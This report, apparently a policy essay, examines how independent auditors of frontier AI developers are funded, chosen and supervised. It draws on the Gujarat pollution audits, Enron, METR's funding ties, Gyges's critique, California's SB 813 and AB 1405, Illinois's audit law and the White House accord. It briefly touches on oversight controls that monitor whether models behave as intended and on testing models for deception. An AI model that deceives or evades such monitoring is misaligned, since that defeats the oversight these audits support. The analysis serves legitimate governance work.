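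The researchers tested the four parts as a package, so they could not measure each one's effect. Reported pollution at plants under the new rules had been falling, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began, which hints that the pay had an effect of its own. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the parts depend on each other. A plant could undo the effect of a higher fee with a side payment, back-checks would be weak if a reputation for leniency still brought in work, and random assignment would fail if the fee didn't cover the cost of measuring. In terms of the model, random assignment removed most of *q*, because a plant could no longer replace an honest auditor, and back-checks raised *p*.

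AI audits are harder to check in this way. A second team can repeat a chimney reading ten days later, but two honest evaluators may judge differently whether a developer's evidence supports its conclusions. The experiment is good evidence that the way auditors are selected and paid can corrupt an audit system, and that changing it can help. It doesn't show how much such changes would help in a market with a handful of developers and not many more evaluators.

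### Enron

The energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001 after hiding debts and losses. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was one of the five largest accounting firms in the world. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting and other work, so a dispute over the accounts would have put both incomes at risk.

Andersen lost its clients and stopped auditing in 2002. Enron was one of the largest clients of its Houston office, so the partners there had more to lose if Enron left than their colleagues elsewhere did. The model should therefore use the *V* and *L* of the people who sign the report. With the firm's values, it would seem to predict strict auditing, because no single client was worth that much to Andersen as a whole. Similarly, an AI evaluator can have many funders and still send a team whose careers depend on one company.

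Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created a body to oversee the auditors of listed companies and restricted the other services auditors could sell to them. Duflo and colleagues note that three former chairmen of the US securities regulator testified in favour of making companies change auditors periodically, but Congress did not adopt the idea. Listed companies still choose and pay their auditors.

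Credit ratings have a similar problem. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. The gap between their ratings was wider where the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake, as the model predicts for a larger *V*.

### What AI evaluators depend on

METR does not charge the companies it assesses. Its listed donors include The Audacious Project, several foundations and Britain's AI Security Institute, and it earns a small part of its income from a contract with the EU's AI Office. It cannot accept donations from employees of frontier developers, or donations made at their direction. This is stricter than an earlier policy, which METR's founder, posting as elizabethbarnes, described as allowing such donations if they did not come from senior decision-makers and made up less than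 half of METR's funding. In August 2026 METR announced about $71 million in commitments from the previous six months, so it is unlikely to need a developer's money.

METR does accept free tokens, the units in which companies sell the use of their models. It calls the amount "significant" and uses the tokens for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic supplied free tokens for the assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and that METR used them mostly for data analysis. Such work can be expensive. The Hugging Face investigation used $400,000 of AI-assisted analysis. Anthropic wants its evaluators to be financially and operationally independent and to hold no equity in the company. An evaluator that relies on free tokens from several developers for its everyday research does not fully meet that description.

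METR could buy tokens with its donations, but nobody sells access to an unreleased model. For METR, *V* is therefore mainly the value of being invited back. In the *Frontier Risk Report*, for which four developers gave it access to their internal models, METR said its need for good relationships with companies had shaped the exercise. It let any company withdraw silently, and it set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to the main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

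METR stands by the report's conclusions, and leaving out weak claims is often good practice. But readers can't see what an evaluator omitted. This report might be missing a borderline claim that METR would have published about a company it never expected to work with again.

In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo Research, by contrast, argues that evaluators should be paid fairly and says it generally asks clients for a market rate. It refuses work where the fee depends on the result, and takes no other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates. Employees with a financial interest in a client take no part in that client's evaluation. These rules prevent a company from buying a particular result, and fees allow an evaluator to grow without waiting for donors. But the auditee-pays problem remains, because a disappointed client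 can hire another evaluator next time.

Evaluators may also depend on developers for future jobs. Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*, reports that AI companies often hire away the few people with the skills to audit them. METR's founder says METR competes directly with the developers for staff. An evaluator who hopes to work for a developer has a personal reason to be lenient, even if the evaluator's employer takes no money from that developer.

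AVERI, Brundage's auditing institute, conducts no audits and so has no client to please. By January 2026 it had raised $7.5 million towards a goal of $13 million, which would pay for 14 staff for two years. Some of the money came from current and former employees of frontier developers, though not from executives. Brundage told Kahn that these were people who "would love to see more accountability". Another donor, the AI Underwriting Company, writes standards that auditors could check companies against, and would benefit if more companies had audits. If these ties bias AVERI's work, they are more likely to make it overstate the need for auditing than excuse a developer.

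### Gyges's case against METR

SE Gyges published the essay *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* on 16 September 2026, shortly after Amodei proposed embedding evaluators and named METR as an example. Gyges's answer is an unqualified no.

The most serious objection in the essay concerns social ties. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside, and that one whose managers had that kind of history with the client's managers might have to as well. Gyges argues that, by that standard, METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic, and suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest and publish the results.

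Gyges also thinks METR is far too small to keep a record of what Anthropic does, let alone check it, even if it were fully independent. METR has told the press that it has about 35 employees, only some of whom evaluate models, while Anthropic employs thousands.

According to the essay, METR refuses cash from the companies but accepts tokens, which are the companies' main product and could be worth millions of dollars. The essay also describes an indirect link between METR and Anthropic through Coefficient Giving, a large funder of nonprofit AI work formerly called Open Philanthropy. According to Gyges, Coefficient Giving's main funders are investors in Anthropic. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. Coefficient Giving funded the organisation from which METR split off, and later funded a RAND Corporation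 programme that gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects that everyone understood the $10 million would go to METR, but admits to having no proof.

Finally, Anthropic can end the arrangement. The essay argues that METR's staff know this, and that Anthropic could instead have signed a contract that gave an auditor enforceable powers. METR had once made a related point in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*. It said that its early work with developers consisted of informal pilots, and that evaluators needed formal arrangements and access commitments, which it did not yet have.

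#### The reply from METR's record

The best reply is that METR has repeatedly contradicted Anthropic in public. In a May 2026 review, for example, it criticised Anthropic's evidence on automated research, including a staff survey. METR then wrote a second version, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, to allow for corrections it expected Anthropic to make. It dropped its complaint about how Anthropic had presented the evidence but kept its criticisms of the survey and the argument. An evaluator that only wanted to please the developer would be unlikely to have published that complaint.

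In November METR went further and questioned whether Anthropic's July models were still below the company's early-warning threshold.

Anthropic also did not punish METR for the criticism. After the harsh review in May, it gave METR extensive internal data in August and desks for six people in October. This evidence suggests that *q*, the chance that METR loses access for being honest, has been fairly low for criticism of this kind.

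METR's ties to developers also come with useful expertise. Developers' safety arguments increasingly depend on details of how they trained a model, and METR's founder says that judging these arguments requires people who might otherwise work at a frontier developer. The field is so small that many such people will have friends at those companies. An accounting firm with no ties would have been less likely to notice that Anthropic's staff survey was a poor way to measure risk from automated research.

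But both of those reviews agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low. The disagreements were about evidence and thresholds, and METR's findings embarrassed the company but did not delay a release. METR may well have been right both times. If dependence did soften its conclusions, though, it most likely did so in overall judgements like these, where the evidence was uncertain and much of it was confidential. No second evaluator with the same access has repeated METR's work, so it has not had the equivalent of a back-check.

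Nobody knows how Anthropic would treat an evaluator who concluded that its best model was too dangerous to use. Its past tolerance of evaluators is weak evidence, because the company would have far more to lose.

Gyges's claim that METR provides no meaningful check is too strong, since METR corrected the public record on a matter that Anthropic's policy treats as important. The objection about size is fair if METR is supposed to watch the whole company, but less so for single questions, such as the acceleration assessment, which needed only a small team. The link through Coefficient Giving should be disclosed, but a donor two steps removed has much less leverage over METR than a company that can withdraw its access. METR's need for skilled people explains why it employs friends of Anthropic's staff, but does not justify sharing a building with them or letting Anthropic alone decide how long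 METR stays.

### What each remedy would fix

| Remedy | What it fixes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled fees | The company can't reward or punish a verifier through its pay | The company may still choose the verifier and control access |
| Assignment by a third party | A lenient reputation no longer wins work | There may be few qualified verifiers, and companies may lobby whoever assigns them |
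| Fixed terms | The company can't dismiss a verifier after a bad report | The verifier may still want a renewal |
| Cooling-off periods | A verifier can't move straight into a job at the company | Friendships, and the hope of a later job |
| Disclosure | Readers can allow for a conflict of interest | The conflict itself |

Under a pooled-fee system, developers would pay into a common fund, perhaps in proportion to their revenue, and the fund would pay the verifiers. The fee has to cover the real cost of the work, or verifiers will skip some of it, as the auditors in Gujarat did. The fund could also pay for back-checks, in which a second evaluator repeats part of an assessment with the same access. If an audit and its repeat each cost $1 million, repeating one in five adds an average of $200,000 per audit. That seems cheap for work that governments and the public may rely on.

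A fund can't buy access, so access needs a similar solution. Kahn notes that the EU's Code of Practice already calls for developers of the riskiest models to give external evaluators free access for testing. If every qualified evaluator has a right to this access, a developer can no longer treat it as a favour and withdraw it from one of them. Free tokens would also raise fewer doubts if developers had to supply them to all evaluators on equal terms.

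Assignment by a third party deals most directly with *q*. Random choice worked in Gujarat partly because more auditors wanted to join the scheme than it could use. In AI, an assigning body might find that only three organisations could assess a particular claim and that two of them had conflicts of interest. It could still rule out those two and assign the third, which is better than leaving the choice to the developer. Anthropic has taken a small step in this direction by letting the trust that helps oversee it approve its outside reviewers, though the company still proposes them.

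After the first round of audits under the EU's Digital Services Act, X replaced the firm that had criticised its handling of systemic risks. A fixed term would have helped in that case. A single long term that neither side can renew works better than a short renewable one, because the verifier has no further contract to win. The drawback is that each new verifier has to learn about the company from scratch. A limit on consecutive years is not enough on its own. In Gujarat, false reporting was widespread despite a three-year limit, because a lenient firm could always find work at other plants.

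Cooling-off periods have to protect independence without making recruitment too hard. A year's wait before joining a developer would make its job offers less attractive, but it might also put off good candidates, who are already scarce, unless the evaluator pays them more or keeps them on salary while they wait. The rule should apply in both directions, so that people don't assess work they did for a former employer or hold shares in a company they evaluate.

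Disclosure is the least expensive remedy and the easiest to start. *Our funding*, by Epoch AI, a research institute that measures AI progress, lists donations of $70,000 or more with dates and amounts, including about $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026. But readers would have to know who funds Coefficient Giving to see a possible connection with Anthropic. If METR cannot remove a conflict of interest, it promises to disclose it in the affected report, where readers are more likely to notice it. Disclosure does help critics, since Gyges's argument about social ties began with one of METR's own disclosures, but it does not make an evaluator less dependent.

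Someone other than the developer could also pay for the audit. Brundage told Kahn that insurers and large customers may demand audits, and an insurer that has to pay for accidents has a good reason to want an accurate report. If the insurer also chose the auditor, a lenient auditor would risk losing the insurer's business instead of winning the developer's. This would work best for losses the insurer would have to cover. Once a disaster is large enough to bankrupt the insurer, a larger one would cost it nothing more, so it would have too little reason to pay auditors to look for the worst risks.

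## Qualifying and supervising the verifiers

An auditor with no conflicts of interest can still be bad at the job, and a company that wants an easy audit may deliberately choose a bad auditor. Someone has to decide who is qualified to audit and stop auditors who do it badly.

A state can start by registering auditors, which means collecting and publishing their details. Licensing goes further by requiring auditors to meet set standards before they may work. California has created a system of designation, which marks some auditors as experts without stopping others from working. Under accreditation, a specialist body confirms that an auditor is competent to do a particular kind of assessment. But competent auditors sometimes do careless audits, so a supervisor also needs to inspect finished audits and be able to suspend the auditors responsible.

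### What SB 813 requires

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The enacted text, which appears in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write the rules for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs). An applicant will have to submit:

- its qualifications
- information showing how it meets the agency's criteria
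- the benchmarks, technologies, metrics and methods it proposes to use
- any documents the agency needs to check the application

The agency must consider whether the applicant can assess the risks of an AI system, has staff or contractors with enough technical expertise, and can manage conflicts of interest. An IVO may charge the company it assesses "reasonable market rates", but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the result. Apollo Research already follows a similar rule, but a company can still reward a lenient verifier by hiring it again.

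An IVO must also have no "operational or management dependence" on the company, and the company must not control the IVO's conclusions. The agency will have to decide what counts as dependence. METR's reliance on developers for free tokens and access to unreleased models would be a hard case.

The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending an IVO's designation. These must cover failure to follow appropriate standards, material misrepresentations, conflicts of interest that impair independence, poor documentation, and conduct that casts doubt on the IVO's integrity, objectivity or competence. They must also cover lapses in cybersecurity, which matter because a thief might find it easier to steal a developer's secrets from its IVO than from the developer itself.

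Each IVO must report every year to the agency and the Legislature, starting no sooner than 12 months after its designation. In the report, the IVO summarises its standards and methods and describes any changes to its application details or to the funding and governance policies that bear on its independence. It may redact trade secrets and security information if it explains the redactions and keeps the unredacted version for five years.

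These reports don't have to include any audit results, so legislators could read several years of them without learning whether an IVO had ever found a serious problem. The law also has no programme for inspecting finished audits. The agency may look at an IVO's work when considering whether to suspend that IVO, but only if it already has some reason for suspicion.

SB 813 does not require developers to hire an IVO or undergo an audit. A designation is therefore a mark of quality, and it will have value only if customers, insurers or courts ask for it or other laws require it.

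### How the bill shrank

The first version offered developers much more. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025), the state's Attorney General would have designated private certifiers. The certificate would have been a defence in lawsuits over injury or property damage caused by a certified model, except against claims of intentional misconduct. The table draws on that analysis, the successive drafts in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026).

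| Version | Who would designate verifiers | What a developer would gain | Who would set the standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | The Attorney General | A defence against claims for injury and property damage | Each certifier, in its own plan |
| A later draft | The Attorney General | A presumption that it had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could try to disprove | Each certifier, within the Attorney General's minimum requirements |
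| June 2026 | A state agency, using a commission's criteria | A way to show that its system went well beyond the legal minimum | A seven-member state commission |
| Enacted | The Government Operations Agency | An audit that a court can weigh but not treat as conclusive | Nobody new; working groups help the agency identify standards |

The March 2025 version would have made certificates so valuable that developers would have had a strong reason to look for the most lenient certifier. The checks on certifiers were weak, because the Attorney General could not modify a certifier's plan and each certifier would have audited its own independence. Fathom, the organisation that sponsored the bill, hoped to become a certifier and thought only a handful of organisations would qualify. The Senate committee warned that immunity from lawsuits discourages companies from taking care.

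That version did have some useful provisions. Designations would have expired after three years, and the Attorney General could have revoked one if the certifier's methods became obsolete or a model it had certified caused significant harm. The enacted law sets no expiry date and lists neither problem as a ground for suspension. A harmful accident is a good reason to examine the model's audit, though it doesn't prove that the audit was bad.

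The commission would have written two sets of standards, one for complying with state law and a more demanding one for safety. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could have the expertise to judge standards in fields from health care to transport. The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, welcomed the 24 August amendments that removed the commission and both sets of standards, but still opposed the bill.

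Losing the standards probably matters more than losing the commission. Two IVOs with the same designation could now use different methods and reach opposite conclusions about the same model. The working groups may narrow these differences by agreeing on existing standards. The groups must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, so people from the companies that IVOs assess will help choose the standards.

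### California's registry and Virginia's study

Newsom signed AB 1405 on the same day. From 1 January 2029, anyone who wants to offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California must first register with the Government Operations Agency. The term means an audit of the controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. A test of whether a model can help someone make a weapon might not count, so some evaluators may not have to register.

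Registration itself requires little. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an auditor supplies contact details, any certifications, a list of the laws it audits under, and a description of itself in up to 500 words. It also submits its operating procedure, including the standards it uses and the basis for any claims that its methods are accurate. There is no examination, and the state must note on its website that registration is not an endorsement.

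The conduct rules for registered auditors are stricter. Auditors may not audit their own work, and their reports must describe any gaps in the evidence or access they had. They must keep the documents behind their results for at least ten years. They may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had a material role at the client in the matter under audit. A former Anthropic engineer can still start auditing OpenAI immediately, which is sensible when so few people understand the technology.

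The legislature weakened the rule on auditors taking jobs with their clients. An earlier draft barred auditors from working for a client for 12 months after an audit. The final law bars people from seeking or accepting a job with the client only while they are taking part in the audit, so they can apply as soon as their work on it ends.

The agency can investigate an auditor after receiving a report of misconduct. Before removing the auditor from the registry, it must give written notice and a reasonable opportunity to fix the problem or contest the decision. This system depends on complaints, but a developer that got an easy audit has no reason to complain, and the public will rarely see enough evidence to. The auditor's employees are the most likely to report misconduct, and the law forbids auditors from retaliating against them.

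Licensed accountants can meet AB 1405's rules on independence, competence and reports by following their profession's standards. If the agency finds that an accountant in good standing has broken the law, it refers the case to the state's accountancy board. This will make it easy for the large accounting firms to enter the market, although Homewood and colleagues rated their AI expertise low.

Virginia considered requiring a full licence to act as an IVO. Under the original version of HB 797, organisations would have applied to the state's information technology agency for the licence, and an advisory board would have helped to audit them (VPAP, 2026). The legislature reduced this to a study, requiring a legislative commission to report by 1 November 2026 on whether an IVO framework was feasible (Virginia General Assembly, *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts*, 2026). The commission had to consider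 whether measurable indicators of AI risk exist, what other states do, and what a framework would cost. It had to examine licensing only if it recommended a framework.

An advantage of Virginia's approach is that, before creating a licence, the state checks whether there are firm criteria to test applicants against. This may not delay licensing much. In *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the Transparency Coalition expects legislators to consider a licensing bill in early 2027 if the study works as intended.

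### An auditor of auditors

Neither California law provides for regular inspection of finished audits. Brundage and colleagues recommend filling this kind of gap with an "auditor of auditors", as well as an accreditation system. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created after Enron's collapse to oversee the auditors of listed companies. The Cato Institute's *Reforming PCAOB* explains that the accounting profession had regulated itself until then. The board is a nonprofit corporation, but the US securities regulator (the SEC) approves its rules and budget, according to NTIA's *Financial Assurance*.

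An earlier proposal, *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2024), focused on having a board develop auditing methods and standards. The PCAOB both sets standards and checks whether auditors follow them.

CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) describes how the PCAOB inspects audit firms. The board inspects firms with at least 100 listed clients every year, and smaller ones at least every three years. Inspectors examine some of each firm's audits and look for cases where the firm gave its opinion without enough evidence. The firm sees a draft report and has 30 days to contest it with the board. After the board issues the final version, the firm has up to 30 days to ask the SEC to review it. The board then publishes the report.

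Inspections can deter false passes even if they miss many. Suppose an auditor would save $5 million, on average, by falsely passing a developer. If inspectors examine one audit in five and recognise half of the false passes they see, the chance of detection is 10%, so the penalty has to exceed $50 million to deter the false pass. An audit firm whose AI business is worth $20 million would profit from the false pass even if detection meant losing all of that business.

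If inspectors examined every audit, the chance of detection would rise to 50%. The same firm would then expect to lose $10 million by cheating, twice what it would save. The PCAOB could never inspect every audit of a listed company, but an AI inspectorate could inspect every audit of a frontier developer because there are so few of them.

### Whether the inspections work

The PCAOB's inspectors have found serious problems at firms with plenty of money and experience. The CLS Blue Sky Blog gives these figures for the Big Four, where a deficient audit is one that lacked enough evidence for the auditor's opinion:

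| Inspection year | Share of inspected audits that were deficient |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 26% |
| 2023 | 26% |
| 2024 | 20% |
| 2025 | 8% |

If a quarter of the inspected audits lacked enough evidence, being licensed and well known doesn't guarantee that an auditor does good work. A deficient audit doesn't mean that the client's accounts were wrong, though.

It is harder to tell whether inspections improve audits. The falling rates suggest that they do, but the latest drop is suspiciously large. If the rate had kept falling as it did the year before, it would have reached 14%, not 8%. At EY, it fell from 28% to 5% in one year. According to the blog, a drop as large as the Big Four's would happen by chance about once in 14,000 times.

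The firms may have improved, or inspectors may have chosen easier audits or become more lenient. The blog suggests leniency, though it describes this as speculative. Under the second Trump administration, the SEC has replaced all but one of the board's members, cut the board's budget and required it to reduce its staff. The board explained the previous year's improvement in a staff study but had published nothing similar for the larger improvement that followed. Outsiders can't determine which explanation is right because the law keeps draft findings and firms' challenges secret.

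In June 2026, the PCAOB proposed dropping a requirement that the largest auditors have an outside expert evaluate their quality controls (Corso, 2026, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). A former board member wants the SEC to absorb the PCAOB (Thomson Reuters, *Former PCAOB Board Member Calls for Sweeping Reforms to Audit Regulator*).

An AI inspectorate would face the same pressures, and the developers it inspects would have powerful clients. Income from a fixed levy would make it harder for politicians to weaken the inspectorate through its budget. It could also publish how many findings its inspectors proposed and how many its leaders removed. The public could then see whether a fall in reported deficiencies came from the inspectors or their leaders, without learning any developer's secrets.

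### The objection about fragmented rules

The software industry's main complaint is that each state will write its own rules. The Business Software Alliance argues in *BSA Calls for Workable, Risk-Based AI Rules in California* that SB 813 and AB 1405 "put the cart before the horse" because national and international standards are still developing. TechNet, another trade group, points to an IVO proposal in Ohio and a pilot programme in Connecticut, and warns that developers could face several technically incompatible sets of "best practices".

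The individual companies were less worried. OpenAI and Anthropic backed both California laws, MLex (2026) reported, although they would prefer national rules.

Fragmentation will cost developers little while they don't have to use IVOs. SB 813 also directs the agency, where practicable, to align its criteria with existing standards and to accept reports companies have prepared for similar requirements. Costs would rise if several states required their own licences, and an evaluator with 35 staff would find them harder to absorb than an accounting firm with a legal department. States could avoid much of this cost by recognising each other's licences.

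The Business Software Alliance makes a better point about quality. Customers and courts may trust the state's designation of an IVO, even though SB 813 does not require minimum experience, accreditation from a recognised body, or independently validated methods. But the group had just welcomed the removal of the standards that would have made the designation more meaningful.

### A small pool of experts

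Strict entry rules are hard to set when hardly anyone does the work. CPA Practice Advisor's *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (2026) argues that the Illinois audit law describes a profession that does not exist. In a letter quoted by the Assembly committee, business groups called the supply of AI auditing "virtually non-existent". Almost nobody would qualify if California required years of experience in auditing AI developers. Accepting experience in other kinds of audit would favor accounting firms over the specialists who understand the models.

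Fees could also keep some auditors out. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) reports that the Government Operations Agency estimated an earlier version of the bill's registry would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. The final law lets the agency charge auditors up to the reasonable cost of running the system. If 50 auditors split the lower estimate equally, each would pay $100,000 a year. KPMG could easily afford that, but a small nonprofit might decide not to register.

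Some auditors want stricter rules. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by a working auditor, argues that a credible market protects careful auditors from cheaper rivals who skip the work. The danger is real because a developer may find it hard to tell a thorough audit from a quick one, or may prefer the quick one. But established auditors also benefit from rules that keep out new competitors.

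A shortage of auditors makes it harder to punish the bad ones. If only three organisations can audit frontier developers, suspending one could leave some developers without a suitable auditor, so the supervisor will hesitate to do it. Financial auditing already has this problem to some extent, since the Big Four audit companies that make up about 80% of the value of the US stock market.

Gujarat's pollution auditors had formal qualifications, but false reporting was still widespread. This suggests putting more effort into inspecting verifiers' work than into screening them at entry. A supervisor of AI verifiers could set fairly easy entry requirements, inspect all of the new organisations' early audits, and suspend those whose work was poor.

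A designation could also cover only the work an organisation does well. A biosecurity laboratory could then test models for dangerous knowledge without having to show that it can audit a company's release procedures. AB 1405 already lets an accounting firm bring in a biologist, because it requires the people on an audit to have the necessary skills collectively. Anthropic has proposed government grants or pooled funds for evaluators, and support for new organisations that want to become evaluators.

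## Legal duties to be audited, and what follows a finding

California will designate expert auditors, but no California law requires a frontier developer to hire one. Illinois was the first US state to require this, starting in 2028. Elsewhere, developers have voluntarily promised audits or are required only to publish documents. The consequences of an auditor's finding depend on who can read it and whether anyone has the power to act on it.

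### Illinois's audit law

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which passed as SB 315, requires audits only of "large frontier developers". A company qualifies if it has trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 operations, and if it and its affiliates had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. A well-funded laboratory with little revenue is therefore exempt, however capable its models are.

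From 1 January 2028, a large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework covering ten topics, including danger thresholds, the security of unreleased models and the risks of using models internally. It must also hire a third party every year to audit its compliance, starting on the same day or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. Because the two duties start together, an auditor who begins work that January will have almost no conduct under the Act to examine. The Act sets no deadline for finishing an audit, so the first public report could appear as late as 2029.

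The auditor checks compliance with one section of the Act, which covers the developer's framework, the reports published with new models, the summaries of internal-use risks that developers regularly send to the state, and a ban on materially false statements about these matters. The duty to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours is in a different section, so a literal reading of the Act leaves it out of the audit, although the auditor would still have to check any commitments about incidents in the company's framework. The omission may be an oversight, because another clause lets developers comply through an equivalent federal regime only if that regime includes audits of incident reporting.

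A developer may not hire an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The Act does not define a financial interest. Shares clearly count, but it is less clear whether METR's free tokens or an accounting firm's consulting contract with the same developer would. The developer still chooses the auditor, can replace it every year and can hire its staff the day after the audit ends.

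The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety, but does not need a state body's approval. A large accounting firm could probably qualify by bringing in a few specialists. The audit must be consistent with "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have such standards for company accounts, but frontier AI safety has no agreed set yet.

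The auditor is entitled to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act. This improves on voluntary access because a developer that refuses is breaking the law. But the Act doesn't mention staff interviews or direct access to models, and a developer could argue that neither is a "material".

The developer may also make the auditor work on its premises and restrict note-taking and copying. Such rules protect secrets, but an auditor who can't keep evidence will find it hard to defend a disputed finding a year later. In California, AB 1405 will require auditors to keep evidence.

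### From the auditor's report to a penalty

The report must contain:

- whether the developer "substantially complied"
- any material deviations, with an explanation of each and recommendations for improvement
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have real authority
- the names of the people who did the audit, any conflicts of interest they have and how the auditor manages them
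- the methods used and the kind of information reviewed
- the lead auditor's signature

Suppose a developer's framework promises that a committee will review every model before release, and the auditor finds that one was released without review. The Act requires the report to include this lapse, with the company's reasons, only if the auditor considers it material, so the auditor's judgment can determine whether it is disclosed.

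Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a copy of the report "with appropriate redactions". It may redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify what it removed, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full report for as long as the model is in use and for five years afterwards.

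The developer also sends the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the Act allows redactions then too. The official who decides whether to sue may therefore know no more than anyone who reads the company's website. Another clause exempts unredacted audit reports in the state's possession from freedom-of-information requests, so legislators apparently expected officials to obtain some, perhaps through a court.

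In the example, the Attorney General could sue because the developer broke its own framework. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Nobody else can sue under the Act. The developer does not have to follow the auditor's recommendations, and the model can stay on sale throughout.

These penalties are small for the companies involved. A developer that only just qualifies, with $500 million in revenue, would pay at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for a first penalty, compared with up to 3%, or $15 million, under the EU's rules. The first penalty for skipping the audit is also up to $1 million, roughly what Brundage and colleagues expect a moderately thorough audit (AAL-2) to cost. The law will probably work mainly through publicity and customers and investors who ask why a report is missing.

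The Act's less noticed disclosure requirement may help the state more than the fines. From 1 January 2027, large developers must file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois. They must also share the cost of administering the Act. Failing to file costs $1,000 a day. The state will publish a list of the developers that have filed, so outsiders can see which companies should be producing audits.

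### California and New York require frameworks without audits

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act share much of the Illinois law's design. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Earlier drafts of both bills would have required independent audits, but legislators removed those provisions.

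SB 53 requires a large developer to explain how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and, when it releases a model, to disclose how far they were involved. The developer can lawfully report that they were not involved at all. California's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to follow the developer's own framework. Without an auditor's report, the office has to rely on whistleblowers, incident reports and what outsiders can work out from published documents.

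A dispute in February 2026 showed how hard that last source is to use. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing a programming model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were necessary only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods. Both sides argued from public text, whereas an auditor could have recorded how OpenAI had interpreted the clause before the release and whether its staff had tested the model's autonomy by then.

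### The White House accord

The most immediate promise of audits is a voluntary one. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

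1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

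This resembles how banks and listed companies organise their controls. The fourth layer goes further than Illinois's law in one respect, since it commits the company to fix problems as well as publish them. But the accord creates no new legal requirements, and Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no means of enforcement. Trump said federal agencies would catch bad actors and named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA. He did not name the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which might have the best legal grounds for pursuing a signatory that falsely advertised an audit, because it can act against companies that deceive consumers.

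The accord originally had no dates. On 3 December, officials met the signatories, with SpaceX now representing xAI, and the White House published a timetable. The dates below come from Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| What each company is to have | Deadline |
|---|---|
| An outside auditor under contract | 31 December 2026 |
| A team of its own staff that watches over model safety | 31 December 2026 |
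| A public plan, with dates, for introducing technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Basic in-house standards that the controls must meet | 31 January 2027 |
| A meeting at which independent directors review compliance (a target only) | 31 January 2027 |

As Stan points out, the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The other deadlines are in an odd order, because companies are to hire their auditors a month before they need to have any standards for the auditors to apply. The board committees are supposed to review compliance by the day those standards are due, before any auditor could have tested whether the controls had worked for any length of time. The wording for the board meeting is also weaker than the rest, because each company only "will aim" to hold it, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

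The auditors' role isn't settled, and three sources describe three different jobs. Under the accord, auditors assess the controls. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) describes their task as assessing whether AI systems work as their designers intended, and the December statement refers to monitoring "model safety". Checking whether engineers followed a release procedure takes different skills from testing a model for deception, but a company could hire a firm that does either and meet the deadline.

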